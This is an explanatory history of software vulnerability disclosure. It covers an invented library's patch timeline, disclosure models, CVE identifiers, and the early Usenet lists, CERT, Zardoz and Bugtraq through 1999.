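# The disclosure of software vulnerabilities: from closed vendor channels and Bugtraq to flaws found by AI

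## What does the disclosure of a vulnerability have to decide?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program's code or behavior that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's commands. Disclosing a vulnerability means telling other people about it. Programmers make such mistakes all the time, and outsiders often find them first. Information about a vulnerability can help users protect themselves, but it can also help an attacker break in. Programmers, researchers, companies and governments have argued since the 1980s over who should receive that information, and when.

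The argument matters in practice. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches. In 31% of the 2025 breaches studied, the attacker got in through a vulnerability. For the first time in the study's 19 years, vulnerabilities were a more common way in than stolen login details.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software companies deal with each other. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces disclosure to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do now that I know this, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?"

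### One invented flaw, day by day

Larder is an invented open-source library, code that other programs use to unpack compressed files. Two volunteers maintain it, and mail servers, backup tools and several versions of Linux include it. Three years ago one of the volunteers introduced a bug that lets a maliciously built file make Larder overwrite parts of the system it runs on. The steps below use invented dates but follow the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of curl, a real and widely used open-source tool for transferring data.

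On day 0 a security researcher, called the finder, notices the mistake and builds a harmless file that demonstrates it. An exploit, by contrast, is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. On day 1 she sends a private report to the volunteers who maintain Larder. In an open-source project, these maintainers fill the place of the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. On day 3 one of them replies that a human has read the report. By day 8 they have reproduced the fault and rated it serious. Triage is this work of deciding whether a reported fault is real, how serious it is and which reports to handle first.

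The maintainers then spend a month on a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. They work on a private copy, and they and the finder agree to an embargo, which means saying nothing until the patch is out. The maintainers also draft an advisory, the public notice that describes the vulnerability, the versions it affects and what users should do.

Most people who run Larder have never heard of it, because it came as part of something else. Those who package, host or build on other people's software are downstream of that software and must ship its patches in turn. So on day 42 the maintainers tell the Linux distributors about the flaw in confidence. curl's team does this no more than seven days before a release, because the rules of the distributors' mailing list for such warnings don't allow longer embargoes. On day 47 the maintainers move the patch into Larder's public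 code, where anyone can read it, and on day 48 they release the new version and the advisory. curl's team allows at most 48 hours between those two steps, for final tests.

Attackers also read advisories. By day 51, one has compared the old code with the new, worked out which flaw the patch fixed, and written an exploit for machines that still run the old version.

| Day | What happens | Who knows of the flaw | What users can do |
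|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Flawed versions are in use for three years | Nobody, or an attacker who keeps quiet | Nothing |
| 0 | The finder discovers the flaw | The finder | Nothing |
| 1–41 | The maintainers confirm it and write a patch | The finder and the maintainers | Nothing |
| 42–46 | Distributors prepare their own packages | Also the distributors' security teams | Nothing |
| 47 | The patch enters the public code | Anyone who reads the code closely | Very little, unless they build from the code |
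| 48 | Release and advisory | Everyone | Install the new version, if they get Larder directly |
| 49–55 | Downstream products ship the patch | Everyone | Install the update when it reaches them |
| 51 | An attacker has a working exploit | Everyone | Install, or switch Larder off |
| 91 | A typical organisation finishes patching | Everyone | – |

A user is exposed while the flawed version is installed and some attacker knows how to use the flaw. If no attacker found it before the finder did, each user is in danger from around day 47 until they install the patch. If an attacker found it a year earlier, users were exposed for that year without knowing it. A vulnerability that attackers know or use before a patch exists is called a zero-day. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research which found that, even after such an attack is detected, the wait for a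 patch has a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. Seven weeks of silence does users great harm if an attacker already knows about the flaw, and none otherwise. The finder and the maintainers of Larder cannot tell which case they are in, and much of the disagreement about disclosure comes from that uncertainty.

Day 91 is based on data from real organisations. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, reported that, in Verizon's study, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability had risen to 43 days, from 32 the year before. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations and looked at the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be under attack. Organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of them, down from 38%. Half of patches take longer than the median, and some take much longer, so on day 91 about half of Larder's users might still be running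 the old version.

It is hard to say how closely real cases resemble this one, because so few of the dates are made public. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered the published, machine-readable dates for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a publication date for 98% of them, a dated patch for 15.7%, and the date the vendor received the report for none. Larder's same-day patch and advisory also look tidier than average. The first recorded patch came after publication in 365 cases, by a median of 13.3 days, and coincided with it in 147. More than half of the recorded patches came from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, so some of that delay probably arose downstream and was not the original vendor's fault.

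### What each party wants from the timing

The finder usually wants a patch and credit for the discovery, but she gets credit only when the flaw becomes public. By Mosk's count, about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. Some finders want money. Large vendors run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports, while the curl project pays nothing.

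Vendors want time before disclosure, partly to test their patches. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris explained that a patch that failed in even 1% of tests could disrupt millions of customers, and that checking a patch against everything else customers run often takes longer than checking that it fixes the vulnerability. A vendor may also want to avoid bad press. Volunteer maintainers have the same testing to do with fewer people.

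Distributors want to hear early enough to ship their packages on the day of the advisory, because any delay after that leaves their users with a publicly known flaw. A coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that passes reports between finders and vendors, wants the parties to move together. Coordinators matter most when one flaw affects many products or a vendor does not answer. Users want a patch that works, and some want a warning before it is ready so they can switch the software off. Attackers who already know the flaw gain from every day of silence, while others can learn about it from a detailed announcement, and both groups gain when users are slow to install the patch.

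Governments run vulnerable systems and want early warning of flaws, but some of their intelligence agencies would rather keep a flaw unpatched and use it against a target. Mosk describes a Chinese law, in force since September 2021, that requires vendors in China to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and bars researchers from publishing details before a patch is available.

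### Three ways to handle the same flaw

Under non-disclosure, the public never hears of Larder's flaw. The finder may tell nobody, either because she hopes no attacker will find the same flaw or because she means to use or sell it. Or she may tell the maintainers, who include the patch in an ordinary update without mentioning it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists protecting trade secrets and avoiding embarrassment among the vendor's motives, and notes that evidence on how well secrecy works is scarce because the cases are hidden. In a milder form of non-disclosure, the vendor warns its customers privately. That can work for a maker of hospital equipment with 60 known buyers, but not for Larder's maintainers, who have no list of their users.

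Full disclosure means telling everyone everything at once, whether or not a patch exists. The finder posts her analysis and her demonstration file to a public mailing list such as Bugtraq on day 0, and the maintainers may first learn of the flaw there. Attackers can start work that afternoon, but administrators can also switch Larder off or block suspicious files, and other researchers can check that the finding is real. Supporters also expect the publicity to force a faster patch. If the maintainers took ten days under pressure instead of 48 in private, users would wait less time for the patch but be in much greater danger during the wait. As a compromise, a finder can publish a warning and hold back the technical details, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure.

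The timeline is an example of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the details become public when a patch is ready or on a date that the parties agree on or the finder announces. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a paper on the European Union's product-security law, describes this as the de facto practice. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends it for most open-source projects. A project can use more than one practice. curl's maintainers keep only flaws of high or critical severity private and ask finders to report the rest in the public issue tracker, where anyone can follow the repair and help with it.

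Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure. The name implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible, which is one of the reasons Microsoft gave it up, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Disclosure Philosophy Rethought* (2010). People have also used it for different practices. For most vendors in 2010, it meant keeping a flaw secret until the vendor had a patch, however long that took. The 2024 paper on the European law uses it to mean keeping the details secret for a fixed period and then releasing them.

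### CVE identifiers

A distributor, a newspaper and a scanning tool may each describe Larder's flaw in different words, but an administrator can tell from its CVE identifier that they mean the same one. This standard public number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and points to a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Organisations called CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign one. That authority is often the vendor, which gives vendors some power over the public account of their flaws. Once an authority has made an identifier public, it has 72 hours to publish the record, which must name at least one product and the type of flaw. A vulnerability can have an identifier before it has a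 patch, and the programme leaves the choice of disclosure policy to others. The list grew by 176,384 entries between January 2024 and October 2026, by Mosk's count.

### Whom to tell, how soon, in what detail, and who decides

Every rule for disclosure has to answer those four questions, and a different answer to any of them would have changed Larder's timeline.

The maintainers have to decide whom to tell before the public. If they had warned the distributors on day 8, packages for every version of Linux could have been ready on day 48. But CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with each added party and each added week of embargo. A leak on day 20 would have made the flaw public before users had a patch.

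The finder must decide when to publish the details. She could wait for as long as the maintainers need, or set a disclosure deadline, commonly 90 days, after which she publishes even without a patch. Either plan may have to change. If attacks begin on day 30, for example, the main reason for silence is gone, and Microsoft's 2010 policy, though cautious in most respects, allowed publication before a patch in that situation. A second researcher may also find the same flaw without having heard of the first (independent rediscovery), and may want to publish at a different time.

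How much detail to publish is a separate decision from when to publish it. An advisory that names only the affected versions is enough for a user who can update at once. An administrator who must keep the old version running for another month needs to know which feature to switch off and what an attack looks like, but much of that also helps attackers. Open-source developers can withhold less, because the patch shows where the mistake was.

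The finder can publish whenever she likes unless a contract or law forbids it. The maintainers control when a patch is ready, and the distributors control when it reaches most machines. In China, the state has taken over part of the decision. Larder's users, who bear the damage if any of these parties judges badly, have no say before day 48.

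## How were flaws handled before public lists existed?

In the early 1980s a person who found a flaw had no coordinator to call and no published policy to follow. Many machines on the early networks ran Unix, an operating system that universities and companies had adapted into many versions. Their administrators talked on Usenet, a set of public discussion groups whose messages passed from computer to computer. On a Unix machine one account, root, can read and change everything, so a flaw that let an ordinary user become root was serious. People who knew about such a flaw came to decide whether to tell a stranger about it mainly by whether the stranger controlled the root account at a respectable site.

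### What people posted and what they mailed

In *security hole*, a Usenet post from April 1984, Steve Summit announced that he had found a "cute way" to break security on many machines running Berkeley's version of Unix. He did not describe the method. Anyone who felt they were "a responsible person" could write to him for the fix.

Stephen Hartley of the University of Vermont did not know of this custom when he posted a flaw publicly that November. In *deceptive mail*, Hartley (1984) apologised and quoted a rebuke he had received. The man who sent it wrote that Hartley's article had been on his system for about two hours, on a Saturday morning, and people there were already starting to exploit the bug. He said Hartley should have posted only a notice and mailed the report to administrators who asked for it from their root accounts.

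A few months later Daniel Cox (1985), in *Publicizing Security Issues*, described mailing details only to root as the policy "used in the past on this net". He was answering Al Filipski, who had argued that a well-known problem was more likely to be fixed and that inexperienced administrators were "sitting ducks". Cox agreed with the first point, but his site had bought Unix without its source code, so he had to request fixes from the supplier and wait for a tape. He expected a published list of ways to become root would leave many systems open for at least a couple of months.

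People still disagree about whether secrecy was the early norm. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* disputes a security veteran's claim that in the beginning there was only full disclosure, citing official notices from January 1990 about Texas Instruments and Apple products that gave no details. On the other side, Mark Crispin (1984), in *security bugs*, recalled that experts on the TOPS-20 operating system regularly discussed flaws and fixes on their mailing list. He complained that Unix users had to settle for "security through obscurity", which favoured a "privileged class" of insiders. Posts about Unix show a mixed custom that lasted for years, in which people announced a flaw publicly but sent the details privately. In June 1989, for example, Seth Robertson posted a censored notice of a flaw in Sun's Unix, *Sun Security Hole*, and kept the full version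 for root users.

Private trading worked well for those inside it. According to one post in *Unix (In)Security*, Unix old-timers knew most of the flaws that reached the press as rumours, and had long ago fixed them on their own systems. Many of those fixes "eventually" made it into some Unix product. But vendors could be left out. Scott Orshan, who helped develop Unix for Sperry's mainframes, learned from a magazine interview that George Goble of Purdue University knew how to become root on any recent version. In *Need info on security bug reported in UNIX Review*, Orshan had to ask Usenet what the flaw was, and he begged readers not to post the answer.

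Intruders also traded flaws, and the two groups overlapped. Stephen Shepherd's *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?* (2003) describes a close circle of hackers, software engineers and security professionals who shared flaws as "Trade Secrets" and used them for both good and malicious purposes. Shepherd wrote long afterwards and dates Bugtraq several years too late, so posts from the time are better evidence.

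### The first vetted list

Lyle McElhaney ran a company system that held confidential business data, and he could not get the information he needed to protect it. McElhaney (1984) complained in *unix security* that knowledge of Unix flaws "seeps, if at all, via word of mouth". He proposed a mailing list for administrators only.

McElhaney reported in *security mail list* (1985) that about 120 people had asked to join by 5 January 1985. He checked each applicant with the root user of the applicant's machine or, if he could not identify the machine, with the site that supplied its mail. He admitted that this was not foolproof. Most of those who gave an opinion wanted no encryption, so descriptions of unfixed flaws travelled unencrypted through other people's computers. McElhaney published the names of those computers and invited their administrators to object, but none did.

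The list was then inactive for about a year, until Andrew Burt of the University of Denver took it over. Burt (1987), in *Unix Security Mailing List reborn*, set stricter rules. An applicant had to be a root user on a machine operated by a company, government body or educational institution. Bulletin boards, home machines and student-run workstations did not count, and their users needed the approval of every root user along the mail route to the nearest acceptable machine. Burt also offered an archive of old messages, about 250 kilobytes in size. He was worried that all the mail of the past year had been requests to join and nobody had sent in an article. Members had little reason to contribute a flaw when they could wait for others to do so. By October 1989 the list had stalled again because its moderator lacked time, according to Lyndon Nerenberg (1989), in *subscribing to the security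 list*.

### Who knew about the flaws behind the Morris worm?

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). It spread partly through a debugging feature in sendmail, a common mail program, and a bug in finger, a program that looked up information about users.

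Within a week Usenet readers were arguing about who had known of the flaws. David Emberson, of the computer maker Sun, wrote that he had heard of the sendmail flaw at least four years earlier from the researcher Matt Bishop, and praised Bishop's conduct. Matt Crawford (1988), in *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris*, quoted Emberson and asked why Sun had kept shipping the flawed program. Others assumed the flaws were well known.

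Chris Torek, a programmer at the University of Maryland, thought this was a myth. In *sendmail/ftpd security-holes raise their ugly heads again*, Torek (1989) insisted that nobody had ever reported the sendmail flaw to Berkeley, whose programmers maintained the software. When people who called the flaw well known had to say how they knew, they cited a friend of a friend. Bill Nowicki, Sun's sendmail engineer at the time, said the flaw "was news to me" in a message that John Chambers (1991) quoted in *Questions about UNIX viruses*.

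Emberson and Nowicki could both be right. If so, one Sun employee knew of the flaw for four years while the colleague responsible for fixing it did not. These accounts suggest that the warning may never have reached the people who could act on it, though the worm is often described as a case of vendors ignoring a warning.

Publicity did get flaws fixed. In *Unix System Security*, David Newall, an Australian programmer, said he was grateful to the worm's author because the flaws "were fixed quickly", though he thought it might have been better to post the program than to run it. But some vendors were slower. In September 1989, ten months after the worm, Chambers tested a commercial workstation and found what looked like the same two holes he had read about, in sendmail and in ftpd, a file-transfer program. He could not be sure, or write a bug report that showed the vendor what was wrong, because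 every published account left out how the attack worked. In the thread that Torek later joined, Chambers (1989) proposed that people post such details after a reasonable time, and suggested six months.

Torek agreed that vendors should have acted by then, but he knew that some had not, so he still refused to post the method and told readers to install Berkeley's latest version. He called this a bootstrap problem because "until there is pressure to fix things, things will not get fixed", and until they are fixed there is pressure to keep quiet. Scott Schwartz (1989) replied that perhaps 90% of hackers had already heard of the bug, and asked what the silence protected. Paul O'Neill (1989) thought Chambers should just tell the vendor, and called vendors' supposed hostility "Pure folklore".

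### CERT's procedure

No organisation was responsible for stopping the worm. An informal network of Internet users stopped it, according to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*. Eugene Spafford of Purdue set up an emergency mailing list called phage. A historian was still trying to recover its messages in 2002, according to Security Digest Archives' *Researcher seeking 'phage' and other security mailing list archives*.

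Six days after the attack, two officials at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a permanent team staffed around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute agreed to create it in Pittsburgh. In a press release on 6 December, DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team and said that no single organisation could keep enough experts to handle every threat. The team would therefore coordinate outside experts, site managers, companies and investigators, and act as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. It later became the CERT Coordination Center.

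When Chambers asked Usenet what to do about his workstation, one reply came from the new team, CERT. In *CERT can help with security issues*, J. Paul Holbrook (1989) explained that anyone could report a flaw by email or a 24-hour telephone line, and CERT would then contact the vendor. CERT knew the engineers who wrote fixes and the managers who decided which fixes to write, and could ask both about progress. Holbrook still encouraged customers to report flaws to the vendor themselves.

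Richard Pethia, CERT's manager, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that, unless there was a major threat, CERT did not publish a vulnerability until someone had developed a repair or workaround, with directions for installing it. CERT then sent an advisory to the whole Internet community. In October 2000, it replaced this open-ended wait with a 45-day limit (CERT/CC, 2000).

The advisories concentrated on what to do. In its first advisory, CERT (1988) told administrators how to check their version of sendmail, that anything older than 5.59 was unsafe, and where to get a repaired ftpd. Some later advisories gave less help. In August 1989, Kenneth van Wyk's *CERT Internet Security Advisory* advised readers to "Check with your vendor and install all of the latest fixes." CERT responded to 132 incidents that year, and Pethia's list shows seven numbered advisories, at least two of which warned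 of attacks.

### Complaints about CERT, and its reasons

Many users valued CERT's service. A contributor to the discussion *CERT* (1993) said that CERT had done "an admirable job" of carrying reports to vendors and fixes back to users. He said the main complaint was that it was too slow.

Delays mattered most when intruders were already exploiting a flaw. In early April 1991, intruders broke into just over 100 sites in the UK. They logged in as ordinary users, used a flaw in Berkeley-derived Unix to become root, and then read stored passwords that let them into other sites. Icarus Sparry of the University of Bath described the attack in *Open Access to Security Info* (1991). When the British administrators first phoned CERT, its staff said they knew of no problem in that area. Two days later, colleagues in Edinburgh captured the intruders' program and worked out what it did. CERT then said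 the flaw was "an old problem, which the major manufacturers were silently closing". Bath and Edinburgh wrote their own patches. In June, administrators were still asking on Usenet why CERT had issued no formal warning.

By Sparry's account, vendors knew of the flaw and intruders were using it, while the administrators under attack had to rediscover it themselves. CERT's rule allowed an earlier warning about a major threat, but CERT decided which threats were major.

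Others complained that private reports put no pressure on vendors. Dan Bernstein had found flaws in the way Unix handled terminals. In *Normal file access permissions handle security*, he wrote that the computer maker Convex insisted its system was secure until he sent code that broke into it, and that Sun distributed a patch after a series of break-ins. Steve Simmons (1991), in *BSD tty security, part 4*, quoted Karl Denninger as saying that another vendor had ignored a flaw until someone posted an exploit, and that CERT had sent its subscribers no notice. In the same thread, Bernstein (1991) announced in April that he would publish programs to test for and exploit the flaws he had found on or around 29 October 1992. Until then, he would give further details only to people who could prove a legitimate interest through a chain of names and phone numbers.

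Critics continued to accuse CERT of delay after its early years. Matthew Gream's *Pro Disclosure* (1994) claimed that, after learning of a program that intruders used to capture passwords from network traffic, CERT took about 18 months to warn the public. The program was an attack tool, so the usual reason for silence, that a flaw had no patch yet, hardly applied. Even Paul Vixie, whose defense of CERT Gream was answering, described its notices as announcing that a hole existed without giving the details.

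Pethia defended keeping flaws private by arguing that publication would help intruders more than administrators. Intruders formed a well-connected community with its own publications and conferences, and they had time to write and share exploits. Administrators were often overworked and struggled to keep up with security news, "much less design patches". If a flaw was announced without a remedy, intruders could therefore use the information at once, while most administrators could not. Holbrook added that any vendor would find it hard to repair a large system and to get the repair to customers.

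Some administrators fitted this description. Bob Johnson (1991), who worked at a US Air Force site, wrote in the thread about the British break-ins that he had no time to hunt for a hole he couldn't fix because he lacked the source code. But he did ask for a "bell for the cat", some way to tell if an intruder was using the flaw, and a few rules of thumb for reducing the danger. CERT could have published that sort of warning before a patch existed. CERT's argument is much stronger against releasing full details than against saying anything at all, and it is weakest when the intruders already have the exploit, as they did in Britain.

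### Zardoz

Administrators who wanted details sooner could apply to Security Digest, a private mailing list that Neil Gorsuch ran from 1989 to 1991. Most people called it Zardoz, after the computer that hosted it. It was one of several such lists. The Security Digest Archives also hold material from another, called Core.

In *Security mailing list*, Neil Gorsuch (1989) said his list existed to warn administrators of serious dangers before they became common knowledge, and to share ways of improving security. Most of its messages explained specific holes and how to fix them. Gorsuch rejected security through obscurity but was unwilling to spread "cracking" methods to the world as soon as they appeared, and he called his list an excellent compromise.

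The typical member administered a large university or company site, or worked on security for a large vendor. Gorsuch checked applicants against two public records: the map of sites that exchanged mail over UUCP, an older system for passing messages between Unix machines, and the official register of Internet sites. The application had to come from the contact listed there or from the site's root account, and include an organisation and a telephone number. He turned away people who wrote as root from a workstation in a university basement because workstations had become so common and so easy to break into that, he said, "root doesn't mean much these days". He also would not accept a home machine as proof of identity, or mail from networks he could not verify. He paid for the list himself and refused to pay for long-distance calls to check who people were.

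Members could receive each message as it arrived or a moderated digest about once a week. In an emergency, they could write to a separate address that sent messages to everyone without waiting for Gorsuch. They discussed sendmail and several operating systems, and one member announced Crack, a program for guessing Unix passwords. They also argued about how much to reveal. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, some would only hint at new bugs. Others said the list was useful only if everyone explained exactly how an attack worked, and opponents answered that the instructions could reach people who would misuse them.

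*Underground* (1997), a narrative history of hackers by Dreyfus and Assange, follows two Australian intruders known as Phoenix and Electron. According to a chapter republished by HackerNoon, they had captured the Zardoz list shortly before the end of February 1990. Phoenix had also broken into the computer of Spafford, one of the list's most active members.

An intruder could get around Gorsuch's checks by breaking into any machine that kept a copy of Zardoz. The list sent copies all over the world, so the whole collection was only as secure as the worst-defended machine that kept one. Each new issue made a stolen archive more valuable, and old issues stayed useful because a hole could remain open on some machines for many months after its discovery.

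The vetting kept out administrators with a good reason to join. Early in October 1989 Gorsuch had 437 letters waiting in his security mailbox, and later that month he reported a backlog of 637 requests. Some may have come from intruders, but the honest administrators still waiting knew less about the holes in their own systems than Phoenix and Electron did four months later. Anyone could subscribe to Bugtraq when it began in 1993.

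## How did Bugtraq change what vendors and users knew?

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 because he was dissatisfied with how existing bodies, particularly CERT, handled flaws. Administrators, vendors' engineers and intruders all received the same messages.

In *FROM THE MODERATOR*, Chasin (1994) reminded Bugtraq subscribers that he wanted them to examine Unix security holes closely, including how attackers could use them and how administrators could close them. The charter did not ask anyone to warn the vendor first or wait for a patch, so finders could publish a flaw even if the vendor objected. They could also withhold details. The posts that Chasin (1995) permitted in *From the moderator* included exploit programs, patches, workarounds and accounts of dealing with vendors and security organisations. He banned passwords, credit card numbers and source code copied without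 permission. He also said that the list was not about breaking into systems, though he could not stop subscribers from using it for that.

### SCO's patches, November 1994

On 28 November 1994 a group of finders called the 8LGM Security Team posted several advisories about SCO UNIX, a version of Unix sold by the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO). The one about login, the program that lets users sign in, is a fair example of a Bugtraq post. 8LGM (1994) named the program and the affected version, and said that any user could become root. The group told readers to get a patch from the vendor, asked which other systems had the same flaw, and said it would not release the exploit until a patch was available.

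SCO had no patch to offer that day, but two of the other advisories included a workaround. 8LGM told administrators to remove the special privileges of a program called prwarn, and advised them to block ordinary users from using at, which runs commands at a chosen time. Administrators could close both holes immediately without SCO's help, but they would lose a feature. The login advisory offered no workaround, so administrators learned little from it except that they were in danger.

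One subscriber, Dave Brookshire (1994), asked why 8LGM, who had always chosen full disclosure, had changed their minds, and whether they had finally given in to the complaints.

SCO responded quickly and put patches on its public server on 29 November, according to a notice that Igor Semenyuk (1994) copied to the list in *8lgm advisories*. Christopher Klaus, of the firm Internet Security Systems, thought this settled the argument about publicity. In *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*, Klaus (1994) reposted SCO's own advisory and asked how long users would have waited if 8LGM had told only SCO and CERT.

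The best evidence on that point came from Bela Lubkin, an SCO employee who said he was not speaking for the company. Lubkin (1994) admitted that 8LGM had reported the flaws "quite a while ago" and that SCO had been given more than enough time to respond. Its programmers had fixed the code for future versions but had not made patches for the products customers were using. They began serious work on those patches only when 8LGM said it was about to publish. Lubkin had been asking for security fixes himself, and he said 8LGM's tactics made it "impossible for management to ignore the problem". But he thought it was extremely rude of 8LGM to refuse a short delay once the work had begun, because SCO then had to send out its patches "in haste and poorly packaged".

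Karl Strickland of 8LGM gave a different account. According to Strickland (1994), SCO at first planned to provide fixes only in its next release. 8LGM had offered to wait another week if SCO gave a reason, but nobody replied. On 25 November, Lubkin had told 8LGM that it would take "a heroic act" to release a patch within six weeks. Patches appeared about two days after the advisories, and Strickland thought that without the advisories users would have been lucky to see one within three months.

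Comparing six weeks with two days exaggerates the effect, because the six weeks were for an official update. In November SCO released preliminary patches that it had not fully tested and would not officially support, and its programmers had already written the repairs. By Lubkin's account, they had started work because of the threat of publication, before 8LGM had published anything.

Eugene Spafford, the Purdue researcher, doubted that publicity had made any difference and bet that SCO would have taken just as long after a private report. Klaus (1994) replied by pointing to Lubkin's admission and said that the first thing a company asks about a problem is how many people know. Lubkin's evidence counts against Spafford, because SCO had already received private reports and customers still had no patches, but it is only one case. Klaus suggested, half joking, that CERT publish a graph of how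 long each vendor took to fix its flaws and whether the public knew about them.

The two sides also argued about when to publish the exploits. 8LGM planned to release them on the Monday after the patches came out. Lubkin asked for a longer delay, so that administrators "in far off corners of the world" could hear about the patches and other vendors could check their own code. Strickland replied that "once you release a patch the game is up". He said that plenty of hackers had the skill and time to take a patch apart and see what it changed, while most administrators did not.

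### Sun and the old sendmail, 1995

In May 1995, 8LGM announced a flaw in version 5 of sendmail, which Sun and other vendors still supplied. The flaw let someone without an account on a machine run programs on it. 8LGM gave the details to CERT to pass on to vendors, and told administrators to install version 8 or get a patch.

Andy Cowley, a Sun customer at a British university, opened a support call on 18 May. Two weeks later he sent Sun an angry letter and copied it to Bugtraq. Cowley (1995) had been told that someone in Sun's security department had the exploit but refused to give it to the engineer responsible for sendmail. He heard this secondhand, but a warning about sendmail may have been lost inside Sun in much the same way before the Morris worm. Cowley concluded that giving Sun time was a waste of effort, and that finders should publish exploits with no grace period.

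On 18 August Fred Cohen (1995), in *CERT Alert on new sendmail bug*, told Bugtraq that he had just received a warning from CERT and asked what the problem was, so that he could protect his system in the meantime. Another subscriber guessed that it was the flaw from May and recommended a tool as an excellent defence. About seven hours later Strickland (1995) confirmed the guess but said that the tool would not help. He also explained that 8LGM had published no exploit because it had promised Sun to wait for a patch, after several long discussions spent mostly convincing Sun that there was a problem at all.

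That annoyed Larry Kealey (1995), who reminded Strickland that Bugtraq was a full disclosure list and that Sun was not the only vendor affected. Kealey wrote that anyone who wanted to make private agreements with Sun was free to do so, but should not post to the list.

Sun seems to have responded to publicity much more slowly than SCO did, but the list's readers still benefited. Cowley's letter included all of 8LGM's advisory, so by 1 June, eleven weeks before CERT's warning, any subscriber could know that version 5 was dangerous and that switching to version 8 would avoid the problem.

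### What each group learned

Bugtraq helped administrators mainly by letting them act without the vendor. They could switch a program off, replace it, or ask strangers whether a proposed defence worked. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq from 1996 to 2001, defended publishing details on similar grounds in posts quoted in InternetNews' *Will Symantec Keep SecurityFocus’ Disclosure Policy?* He asked how anyone but the vendor could develop countermeasures without details, and how developers of scanning tools could make their tools detect a new flaw. Users also needed a way to check patches, because some vendors took several attempts to get one right. Some vendors refused to cooperate or no longer existed.

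Small software projects were in a similar position to users. Strickland had fixed a remote login flaw in FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. When he asked CERT for information about it, CERT refused, and he had to find out elsewhere. He called CERT a "one-way channel" and said Lubkin was deluding himself if he thought it would share details with people who maintained free software. Such volunteers could read Bugtraq on the same terms as a large vendor.

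SCO learned little about its flaws from Bugtraq, since 8LGM had already reported them. But its customers now knew about them too, and could watch how SCO responded. Levy later recalled that vendors "weren't making any patches". SCO did make some, but they were of little use to customers who needed a patch for the version they owned. Klaus thought administrators could also get money for patching from their managers more easily if everyone on the Internet knew about a flaw than if a vendor had issued a patch and nobody could say what it was for.

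Attackers read the same posts. In March 1994 a subscriber reported that someone had tried to use a sendmail hole that the list had been discussing, and called this a very good argument for full disclosure. Another replied that it was an argument against disclosure, because someone unscrupulous would abuse the holes that people broadcast. Dave Hayes (1994) told the objector to take the argument to Usenet because "Bugtraq is pro-disclosure", and asked how to test for the hole. Nobody in the exchange established whether the attacker had learned of the hole from Bugtraq.

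Withholding details of a flaw did not keep exploits from attackers either. Levy (*Administrivia*, August 1999) pointed to an exploit that had been available in the underground while the details of the flaw were kept from the public.

### The moderators

At first nobody checked messages before they went out. In October 1994, when the list had about 2,000 members, Chasin returned from an absence to find it had "turned into nothing but net.noise". He said he did not want to moderate each message but would if the noise continued. In February 1995, Chasin (1995) threatened in *Message from the moderator* to remove anyone who broke the guidelines and to ban their entire domain. By 19 May the list had 2,500 subscribers, and he had removed 43 people in two days. Moderation began on 5 June, the day the list moved to NetSpace, a project at Brown University.

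Subscribers now received a message only after the moderator approved it, so the list stopped when he was away. By the spring of 1996 Chasin could no longer do the job, and Bugtraq had not operated for some time. Levy, who wrote under the name Aleph One, took over. He announced the change on 14 May 1996 in *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (aleph1, 1996), which is in the list's archive, so the accounts that say he started on 14 June are wrong. He kept the charter and promised to fill in until Chasin came back "from the net-dead".

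Levy moderated Bugtraq until 15 October 2001, spending anything from a few minutes to several hours a day on the list. When he took a holiday in August 1997, his stand-in failed to approve any messages, and the list was silent for several days. In February 2000 he apologised in *Administrivia* (Levy, 2000) for a "trickle of messages" during a week when attacks designed to overload websites had kept him and his colleagues busy.

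The list kept growing despite all this. *Happy New Years from BugTraq* (Aleph One, 1998) reported more than 16,000 subscribers at the start of 1998, ten thousand more than a year earlier. The list had over 26,000 by January 1999, according to *Happy New Year from BugTraq* (Aleph One, 1999), and over 40,000 by February 2000, sixteen times the number in May 1995. By then, someone who found a flaw and posted it to Bugtraq could reach more people in an afternoon than Zardoz would ever have admitted as members. When Levy stepped down, LWN's *Security* page called Bugtraq the "premier, required-reading list" for anyone interested in computer and network security. He handed it to David Ahmad, a colleague who had already been standing in for him (Levy, 2001).

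### SecurityFocus, Symantec and the paid service

In June 1999, Aleph One (1999) announced that SecurityFocus, a new company he had helped found, would take over Bugtraq. He would remain the moderator, under the same rules. The company also offered a free, searchable database of vulnerabilities, which its staff had compiled from five years of Bugtraq and many other lists and newsgroups. Administrators could now look up a product by name instead of reading old messages. Aleph One called the database "a shining example" of what full disclosure had done for the industry.

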